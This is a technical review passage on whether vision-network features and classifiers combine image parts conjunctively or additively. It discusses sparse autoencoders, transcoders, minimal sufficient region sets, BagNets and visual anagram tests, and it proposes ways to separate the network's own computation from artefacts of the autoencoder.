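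A freight-car latent in layer 10 draws on latents for graffiti, containers and wheels in layer 9. Graffiti is a misleading cue for freight cars, and the paper examined seven classes with known misleading cues. Removing the cue's latent made the class score better at separating photographs of the real object from photographs with only the cue. The average AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall accuracy barely changed, from 84.9% to 84.8%. The most likely explanation is that the cues had been raising the class score even without the object, which a strict conjunction of cue and object would not allow. This is evidence about class scores, and the freight-car latent itself could still require both graffiti and a container.

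Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, study how much each layer contributes to the result. A cross-layer transcoder predicts the output of the MLP in layer j from sparse features zᵢ in that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷⱼ = Σ_{i≤j} zᵢ W_{i→j}

Because the prediction is a sum, it splits exactly into one share per layer. In CLIP, the patch tokens drew mostly on their own layer, while the class token drew on many. On ImageNet-100, removing the most important layer's share of the final prediction lowered accuracy from 80.54% to 74.94%. Keeping only the four most important of the 12 layers gave 80.56%. Removing the most important layer's share lowered accuracy less on the other two datasets, for example from 61.31% to 59.68% on CIFAR-100.

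These results suggest that evidence for a class-token latent can arrive from several depths, so examining only the layer before it may miss a part. They don't show how parts combine, because the shares are assigned to layers and the transcoder replaces only the MLPs, not the attention that brings distant parts together. The transcoder also approximates the early processing of patches less well, and a network would detect many of the parts there. Replacing every MLP for all tokens lowered accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 80.42% to 68.90%, while replacing them for the class token alone did not reduce accuracy.

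Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest link between local parts and a whole-image latent in *From Activation to Intervention*. They trained one SAE on the final class token of DINOv3, a vision transformer, and another on its patch tokens one layer earlier. For each class-token latent, they used gradients to find patch latents that were both active and influential. They combined the directions of these patch latents into one and moved the relevant patches along it. They then used a decoder to turn the edited patches into an image and ran that image through the encoder to check whether the class-token latent had changed as intended.

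They sampled 128 class-token latents from a model of bird photographs, with five images for each. Editing the supporting patch latents moved the class-token latent in the intended direction 87.0% of the time. When they edited a single patch latent and then measured that same latent, it moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. For one class-token latent, the main supporting latents seemed to capture the presence of an object, its colour and its shape.

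Gu and colleagues write that such components "jointly support" the class-token latent, a phrase that fits a sum as well as a conjunction. They changed all the selected latents together, and when they varied how many they changed, they added latents in order of importance. Their method seems well suited to the missing comparison, which is to lower the colour latent alone, the shape latent alone, and then both.

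### When the autoencoder makes the conjunction

Even a latent that passes every test with masked images may not reflect a combination in the network. Suppose a layer represents eyes and nose as two perpendicular unit vectors and adds them when both are present. An SAE can have one latent for each part and also a third for the pair, pointing halfway between the two vectors.

The penalty λ‖z‖₁ is lower for the second arrangement. As *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* explains, training fixes the length of each latent's direction at 1, because otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by pairing tiny activations with long directions. The sum of the two part directions has length √2, so the pair latent reproduces it with an activation of about 1.41.

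| Image shows | Two latents (eyes, nose) | Penalty ÷ λ | Three latents (eyes, nose, pair) | Penalty ÷ λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes only | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Nose only | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both arrangements reconstruct the layer perfectly, but the second, which includes a latent for the pair, reduces the penalty by 29% whenever the two parts appear together. An ordinary encoder can produce this arrangement. If x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of the eyes and nose signals, the pair latent is ReLU(1.41x₁ + 1.41x₂ − 1.41) and the eyes latent is ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The pair latent is then perfectly conjunctive, although the network only adds the two signals. Training similarly favors a pair latent in SAEs that limit the number of active latents instead of penalizing their size, since the pair then needs one active latent instead of two.

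This solution requires a spare latent, so it is more likely in a large SAE. With three colours and three shapes, a small SAE may have room for only six latents, one for each property. A larger SAE can have a separate latent for each of the nine combinations.

Without a spare latent, a merged latent responds to either part alone about half as strongly as to both, so it looks additive. It also reconstructs a lone part badly. With λ = 0.1, merging the two latents lowers the training loss only if more than about 89% of the images that contain either part contain both. The penalty can therefore favour merging without producing a false conjunction.

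Experiments with artificial data give mixed results. The first dataset was flawed, and a commenter on the same post raised a similar objection to the second, because data spread evenly over a square has its main directions along the diagonals. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, found that a simple autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered the features that had generated their data, so merging isn't inevitable. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that an SAE mixes correlated features if it has too few or too many active latents. That work used toy and language models, but it is a good reason to test more than one sparsity setting in vision.

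The table also shows a form of absorption, because the eyes latent turns off on complete faces and the pair latent represents the eyes instead. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* shows that, depending on the strength of the penalty, this can happen even when the features don't always occur together. If the features' strengths vary, the general latent sometimes responds weakly instead of turning off.

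The same toy models suggest tying the encoder to the decoder as a remedy, so that each latent reads along the direction it writes. In the example, the eyes latent could then no longer subtract the nose signal, so it would stay active on complete faces and the pair latent would no longer save anything.

An SAE can also split one concept across several latents. Mencattini and colleagues attribute the holes in activation maps to a training objective that scores each patch separately. Rearranging an image's patches, together with their latents, would not change the loss, so the objective does not favour using the same latent across neighbouring patches of one object.

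Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, divides the latents into two groups, one for content that neighbouring patches share and one for local detail. It recovered known concepts better than a standard SAE in 288 of 300 settings with artificial data. They also tested it on DINOv2, another vision transformer, using photographs of scenes. For SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents, the score for how well the best latent matched each labelled class rose from 57.5 to 65.4. The score for how consistently latents covered a region rose from 15.5 to 25.9. Reconstruction became worse, mostly in fine detail.

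Fragmentation could make a simple feature look conjunctive. Suppose one latent responds to eyes next to fur and another to eyes next to bare skin. Each seems to require a combination, but together they just detect eyes. Mencattini and colleagues didn't test combinations of parts, so it is unclear how often this happens. Spatial-SAE alone can't show whether the network combines parts, because it calculates some of a patch's latents from the neighbouring patches. It could therefore combine an eye in one patch with a nose in the next even if the network had kept them separate.

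### Separating the network's work from the autoencoder's

The quickest check compares the latent's value before and after its threshold. For the pair latent in the table, the interaction is zero before the ReLU and 1.41 after it, so the SAE's threshold created the conjunction. A standard encoder is linear up to the ReLU, so a large interaction before that point must come from the network. This doesn't hold for Spatial-SAE, whose encoder uses attention. In an SAE that keeps only the largest latents, the effective threshold also depends on the other latents active on the image, so the value before the selection is worth recording as well.

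Retraining the SAE with new random seeds shows whether the latent depends on one particular training run. Kim and colleagues cite work reporting that standard SAE dictionaries can be unstable. A latent that recurs across seeds could still be a false conjunction, because the training objective favors merging features in every run. Changing the dictionary size, sparsity or weight tying is more informative. If smaller SAEs have separate latents for eyes and nose that both stay active on whole faces, and the pair latent appears only in the largest SAE, the SAE probably created the conjunction. However, a genuine but rare conjunction may also get its own latent only in a large dictionary.

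It also helps to know whether the layer represents the parts separately. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum trained to predict a label from a layer's activations, can test this for each part, using images with eyes only, a nose only, both, or neither. If both probes work, the layer contains the separate signals that the SAE could have merged, though it may also contain a combined signal.

A probe for "exactly one of the two parts" is more useful than a probe for "both parts". No weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ can separate images with exactly one part from images with both or neither. If the probe succeeds on new images, the layer must therefore contain some nonlinear combination of the parts, although the latent may not use it. A probe for "both parts" could succeed even if the network only adds x₁ and x₂, because x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 is above zero only when both parts are present.

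The most direct check removes one part's signal inside the network. The researcher finds the directions for eyes and nose in an earlier layer, runs the complete photograph, and removes each signal alone and then both. For a target feature that reaches 1 on the complete image, the predictions are:

| Rule | Nothing removed | Eyes signal removed | Nose signal removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
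| Disjunctive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Additive | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conjunctive | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The photograph stays intact, so no grey box or invented background can distort the network's response. If the target is an SAE latent, its value before the threshold matters here too, because the SAE's threshold could itself cause the collapse.

Removing a latent doesn't always remove the information about the part. If absorption has already turned off the eyes latent on whole faces, setting it to zero changes nothing, and the target will seem not to depend on the eyes even if it does. Other latents, or activity that the SAE failed to reconstruct, may also carry the information. The researcher can therefore check that a probe for eyes fails after the removal. As a control, the researcher can remove an unrelated signal of similar size. If the target's activation also collapses, the intervention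 has probably disrupted the network in general, and the first collapse is weak evidence that the target depends on eyes.

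## Whether whole networks combine parts or count them

Each test of a single feature covers only a few parts, so these tests can't show how common it is for a network to need several parts at once. Studies of a classifier's final decision cover thousands of images and dozens of networks, and give a rough idea of which networks depend on several regions together and therefore where a search for conjunctive features is likely to succeed. For a classifier, v(S) is usually the probability it assigns, with only the regions in S visible, to the class it chose for the complete image.

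### The smallest sets of regions that are enough

A minimal sufficient set keeps v(S) close to its value for the complete image, and none of its smaller subsets does. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, require the set to keep at least 90% of the probability that the network gives the complete image. One image can have several such sets. For example, a network might recognise a bird from its head and a wing, or from its tail and feet.

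With a 90% threshold, the four response rules give the following sets for eyes and a nose:

| Response rule | Minimal sufficient sets | Response left after removing one part from a set |
|---|---|---|
| Single-cue (eyes) | {eyes} | 0 |
| Disjunctive | {eyes} and {nose} | 0 |
| Additive | {eyes, nose} | 0.5 |
| Conjunctive | {eyes, nose} | 0 |

To tell an additive feature from a conjunctive one, we need to know both the sets and how far the response falls when a part is missing.

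The minimal sufficient sets also depend on the threshold. In the invented "roaring face" example, the eyes and nose form such a set at a threshold of 80%, but at 90% the set has to include the mouth.

A set of 49 image patches has about 563 trillion subsets, too many to test, so researchers use a beam search, which follows only the most promising ones. The search in *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) starts with the whole image blurred and tries unblurring each region. It records any set of regions that passes the threshold, keeps the best few of the others, and adds another region to each. At the end, it discards any set that contains a smaller successful one.

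Like the search for logical formulas, this one can miss a conjunction whose separate parts score poorly. Suppose it keeps only one set at each step and uses the 80% threshold on the "roaring face" activations. It starts with the mouth (0.3), adds the eyes (0.6) and then the nose (3.0), and reports all three parts. It never tries the eyes and nose without the mouth. If it kept two sets at each step, it would also keep the eyes and find the pair.

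### Counting partial sets that still work

Jiang and colleagues searched the first 5,000 ImageNet validation images for minimal sufficient sets of patches, blurring the hidden patches and keeping five sets at each step. They then removed patches one at a time from each minimal sufficient set and counted the smaller sets, or sub-explanations, that kept at least a given share of the full probability.

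The networks compared had similar accuracy. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers, and the distilled transformers learned partly by imitating a convolutional network.

| Network | Type | Sets per image | Patches per set | Sub-explanations keeping ≥80% | Sub-explanations keeping ≥50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Older convolutional | 6.9 | 7.2 | 27 | 330 |
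| ResNet50 | Older convolutional | 6.8 | 7.3 | 54 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 | Convolutional, newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 89 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional, transformer-like | 10.3 | 6.1 | 980 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 222 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | Transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 | 72 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S distilled | Distilled transformer | 10.2 | 5.8 | 58 | 468 |
| LeViT-256 | Distilled transformer | 12.6 | 5.5 | 55 | 254 |

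ConvNeXt and the ordinary transformers keep half of their confidence on thousands of partial sets of patches, while the other networks do so on only hundreds. Jiang and colleagues call the first behaviour "compositional" because these networks build a decision from many patches, and losing a few only lowers their confidence. They call the other behaviour "disjunctive" because the network can use any of several small sets but loses confidence quickly when a set is incomplete.

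The newer convolutional networks and the distilled transformers fit the second description well. VGG19 and the original ResNet50 fit it less well, because they have fewer sets, each with about seven patches. Since they also have few sub-explanations, they seem to come closest to needing every patch in a fairly large set.

Set size affects the number of sub-explanations, because a set of eight patches has 254 smaller non-empty subsets and a set of six has only 62. But it can't fully explain the differences between networks, since ConvNeXt-T has smaller sets than ResNet50 on average yet 18 times as many sub-explanations. A minority of images probably contributes much of the total. Swin-T's 8.9 sets per image would have at most about 2,300 sub-explanations if they all had eight patches, so images with much larger sets must raise the average. Jiang and colleagues note that all the networks behave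 alike on many images.

The size of the gap also depends on the fill-in. With grey instead of blur, the count falls from 7,268 to 1,374 for Swin-T and from 5,360 to 769 for ConvNeXt-T, but only from 297 to 234 for ResNet50. The networks stay in the same order, and the main differences also remained when Jiang and colleagues retrained several networks with three random seeds.

Normalisation, the step that rescales activations between layers, mattered more than attention, which they had expected to explain the difference. Batch normalisation, common in convolutional networks, rescales each channel separately. Layer normalisation, common in transformers, rescales the channels together, and group normalisation rescales them in groups.

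In a ConvNeXt with smaller filters, replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation cut the number of sub-explanations that keep at least 50% from 3,090 to 673. In a Swin transformer with smaller attention windows, the same change cut the number from 4,276 to 943. Group normalisation raised both counts above 7,000. Accuracy differed by about one percentage point at most, so the networks reached similar accuracy in different ways. With batch normalisation, a few channels had much larger activations than the rest, which may be why removing one patch could have such a large effect.

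### Why a gradual fall isn't a strict "and"

The networks that Jiang and colleagues call "compositional" are closer to additive than to conjunctive, because a network that needed every patch in a set would have no sub-explanations. This is nearly the opposite of what "compositional" and "jointly" ordinarily suggest, which is that the parts need each other. Jiang and colleagues recognise this, writing that batch normalisation makes the relationship more like logical ANDs and ORs and less like a linear sum.

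A steep fall doesn't establish a conjunction either. Suppose four patches each add a fixed amount to the log-odds of a class. In one network the log-odds start at −4 and each patch adds 2, and in another they start at −20 and each patch adds 6.

| Patches visible | Log-odds, 2 per patch | Probability | Log-odds, 6 per patch | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.98 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.88 | −2 | 0.12 |
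| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | −8 | <0.001 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.12 | −14 | <0.001 |
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 | −20 | <0.001 |

In both networks, the minimal sufficient set is all four patches, because any three give less than 90% of the full probability. The first network has ten sub-explanations that keep at least half of that probability, and the second has none. Both networks simply add evidence, although the lack of sub-explanations makes the second look like a strict "and".

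Each patch's contribution could come from a separate single-cue feature, so a decision can depend on four regions together even if the network has no conjunctive features. Sub-explanation counts are useful for choosing networks and images to study. A researcher would have to repeat the count with log-odds, or with the activation of a particular feature, to find out whether parts interact.

### Alternatives made of named parts

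Patches don't have names, so a list of minimal sufficient sets is hard to summarise across images. Vasu and colleagues use labelled objects and parts instead, so they can write each set as a conjunction, such as "wall AND bed", and join the alternatives with OR. Here AND means that showing the network both things together was enough to preserve its score, unlike the AND in compositional explanations, which is applied pixel by pixel.

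They tested VGG-19 and a vision transformer on scenes from ADE20K and on objects with labelled parts from Pascal-Parts. The sets most often contained about three things. To describe a whole class, a second algorithm repeatedly picks the set that explains the most images not yet covered. About 20 sets covered roughly 85% of the validation images in the two classes they plotted, streets and bedrooms.

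The most common sets for bedrooms were:

| Minimal sufficient set | Share of bedroom images |
|---|---|
| Bed | 26% |
| Wall and bed | 25% |
| Wall and background | 7% |
| Wall and sofa | 5% |
| Wall | 4% |
| Wall, floor and bed | 3% |

In ordinary logic, "bed OR (wall AND bed)" is the same as "bed". Vasu and colleagues explain that their formula means something else, because each set comes from different photographs. In a quarter of the bedrooms, the bed alone wasn't enough, but the bed and wall together were.

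The size of the difference is unknown. The threshold is 95% of the class score, so a bed that gave 94% of the score alone would count as needing a wall, just like a bed that gave none of it. The threshold applies to the raw score rather than the probability, so adding the same constant to every class score could change which sets pass, even though it would leave the predictions unchanged.

The formulas seem to describe VGG-19 better than the transformer. When Vasu and colleagues removed everything named in an image's sets, VGG-19 kept 11% of its score on ADE20K and the transformer kept 31%, although the figures varied widely between images. The transformer must have relied on other evidence, perhaps objects too weak to form a sufficient set by themselves.

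### Networks with no access to arrangement

A minimal sufficient set lists which regions a network needs but leaves them in their original places, so it doesn't show whether the network also needs them to be arranged correctly. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduces BagNets, which show how much a classifier can do without information about how regions are arranged.

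A BagNet computes the evidence for every class in each patch of an image, using patches 9, 17 or 33 pixels on a side, and averages the results. Moving well-separated pieces of the image around would leave the average unchanged. With 33-pixel patches, each about 2% of a standard image, the correct class was among the network's top five predictions 87.6% of the time. With 17-pixel patches the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet.

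Some of the evidence was accidental. The network often recognised the tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the person holding it up. Brendel and Bethge also point out that five unconnected wheels would give a network of this kind more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle. It counts parts, and distant parts have no effect on one another, but it would still give a confident answer only when enough parts were visible. Within one patch, however, its features can combine parts in any way. If a face is small enough for an eye and the nose to fit inside a 33-pixel patch, a BagNet could have a conjunctive feature for them.

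To see whether ordinary networks also add up evidence, Brendel and Bethge masked patches spread across an image one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, masking them all lowers the class score by the sum of the separate drops if the patches are far enough apart. In VGG-16, the joint drop and the sum were closely correlated for patches more than about 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction between patches. Correlation is a lenient measure here, because it would still be perfect if the joint drop were always twice the sum.

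They also scrambled photographs with an algorithm that preserves local texture but destroys overall shape. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the images hard to recognise. The algorithm doesn't work for ResNets or DenseNets, so this result doesn't extend to them, and all of these networks are now old.

### Scrambled faces

A simpler way to test whether a model responds to the arrangement of parts is to cut an image into pieces and rearrange them. *Invariant visual object recognition* did this with two models of the visual cortex, using the faces of eight people, each in five views. VisNet has four layers of competing units and learns to link views that follow one another in time. HMAX compares the image with stored templates and discards much of the information about where each match occurs.

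VisNet identified all the faces correctly after training. When the researchers cut the faces into quarters and shuffled them, its accuracy fell to 12.5%, which is chance for eight faces. One unit that had responded to all five views of a face did not respond to the scrambled versions. A unit in HMAX still responded about as strongly to scrambled faces as it had before.

The HMAX result is easier to interpret, since a unit that responds equally to both versions can't depend on how the quarters fit together. VisNet's units could have failed to respond to the scrambled image for several reasons. Shuffling also moves each part to a new place, as it did in the recordings from neurons. VisNet also sets its firing threshold according to the activity of the whole layer, so a unit can stop firing because others respond more strongly to the scrambled image.

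Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, altered animal silhouettes more gently. They flipped the bottom half of each silhouette and rejoined it to the top, which disrupted the animal's overall configuration but preserved its local features. They concluded that standard networks don't capture people's sensitivity to configuration. A later paper points out that the flip has no effect on symmetrical shapes.

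### Two pictures from the same pieces

That later paper, *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025), uses pairs of intact pictures instead of comparing a normal image with a broken one. In each pair, the same 16 square pieces, made by an image generator, form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. The 72 pairs cover nine kinds of animal. A network's Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which it recognises both pictures.

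Random guessing would give 1 in 81, or about 1.2%. A network that ignored arrangement completely would score zero, because it would give the same answer to both pictures. The study tested 86 networks, including these:

| Network | Training | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images matched with text | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Images matched with text | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 61.1% |
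| ViT-B/16 | Labelled images | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled images | 16.7% |
| BagNet-33 | Labelled images, 33-pixel patches | 5.5% |

The best networks came close to human performance. SigLIP and the ordinary ViT-B/16 scored very differently even though both are transformers of the same type with similar ImageNet accuracies (75.0% and 76.4%), so training evidently matters a great deal. With only 72 pairs, each score has a margin of error of up to about 12 percentage points, so the difference between ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 could be due to chance.

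Part of the gap could also reflect how familiar each network is with the style of the pictures, which are painted in black on a grey background. A network that doesn't recognise such paintings will score badly however well it uses arrangement. Networks trained on captioned images from the web may have seen more paintings than those trained on ImageNet photographs. SigLIP also produced its answers by comparing each image with text, while most of the others used a trained classifier. Scores for ordinary paintings in the same style would help separate these explanations.

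An older measure, shape bias, doesn't capture the same ability. It uses images such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin and records whether the network classifies them by shape or by texture, so it rises if the network gets either better at shape or worse at texture. Doshi and colleagues found that three training methods known to increase shape bias had little or no effect on the Configural Shape Score.

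New cues where the pieces join could help a network solve the anagrams, just as a corner helps a cell that seems to need two bars. Doshi and colleagues argue against this because BagNets process patches that span the joins and still do badly. This is good evidence against cues smaller than 33 pixels, but it doesn't exclude larger ones, such as half a head formed by two neighbouring pieces, each about 64 pixels wide.

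### Where arrangement starts to matter

Doshi and colleagues also looked for the layers responsible by restricting attention in one layer of DINOv2 at a time. Each patch could attend only to patches within two steps of it, or only to patches farther away, while the class token kept its full access. Restricting attention to nearby patches greatly reduced the score, especially in the middle layers, but restricting it to distant patches had little effect. They concluded that long-range attention is necessary and sufficient.

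The two conditions aren't evenly matched, however. On a 256-patch grid, an interior patch has only 13 patches within two steps, including itself, so one condition removes about 95% of the available patches and the other about 5%. Allowing attention to 13 randomly chosen distant patches would be a fairer comparison. But the same masks had less effect on the low-scoring ViT-B/16, which suggests that DINOv2 relies more on distant patches.

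Comparing whole layers points to similar depths. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, two pictures made from the same pieces had more similar activations than two pictures of the same animal. Just past the middle, showing the same animal began to affect similarity, and by the end, having the same pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, having the same pieces had a larger effect than showing the same animal at every depth. For a high-scoring transformer, the middle and later layers seem sensible places to look for features that depend on arrangement.

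Tang, Chin and colleagues (2022), in *The contribution of object identity and configuration to scene representation*, found apparently the reverse in four convolutional networks. Changes to a scene's layout had more effect in early layers, and changes to its objects had more effect in later layers. Both findings can be right, because each early unit covers only a small area, so moving an object changes which units respond even if none of them combines features.

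Other evidence suggests that networks use arrangement when their training rewards it. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* reports that two networks trained to recognise faces detected changes to both the features of a face and their layout. In *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition* (2025), networks identified composite letters and relied more on arrangement than on local details when either could identify the letter. *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) introduces another measure of configural processing, but still describes networks as often relying heavily on local texture.

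### From arrangement back to single features

A network could score perfectly on the anagrams without having conjunctive features. Suppose there are two pieces, A and B. A network adds 1 to its score for "wolf" if A is on the left and another 1 if B is on the right. It adds 1 to its score for "elephant" for each piece on the opposite side. The order AB gives "wolf" 2 and "elephant" 0, while BA gives the reverse, so the network recognises both pictures. Each contribution depends on one piece and its position, and no feature needs both pieces. BagNets can't use this method because they average over positions, but other networks can.

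A feature that responds the same way however the parts are arranged doesn't necessarily respond to each part separately. The table gives the expected responses of four features to a face, to a scrambled version with the eyes at the bottom, and to each part alone in its usual place.

| What the feature responds to | Complete face | Scrambled face | Eyes alone | Nose alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes and nose together, anywhere | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
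| The sum of eyes and nose, anywhere | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Eyes above a nose | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eyes in the upper half of the image | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first feature is fully conjunctive but isn't affected by scrambling, while the last needs only one part but turns off when the image is scrambled. Scrambling therefore can't replace testing with images of single parts. The size of the pieces also matters. A quarter of a face may contain a whole eye and half of the nose, so a feature that needs those two in their normal arrangement could stay active after the quarters have moved.

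Anagrams could help test a latent such as "roaring face". One arrangement of the pieces might show a lion's face and another a turtle, with the same fragments in both pictures and no grey box or blur covering anything. A much higher activation for the lion would mean that the latent depends on where the pieces are or on what they form where they meet. Showing the lion's eyes alone and its nose alone, in the same positions as before, would then test whether the latent needs both.
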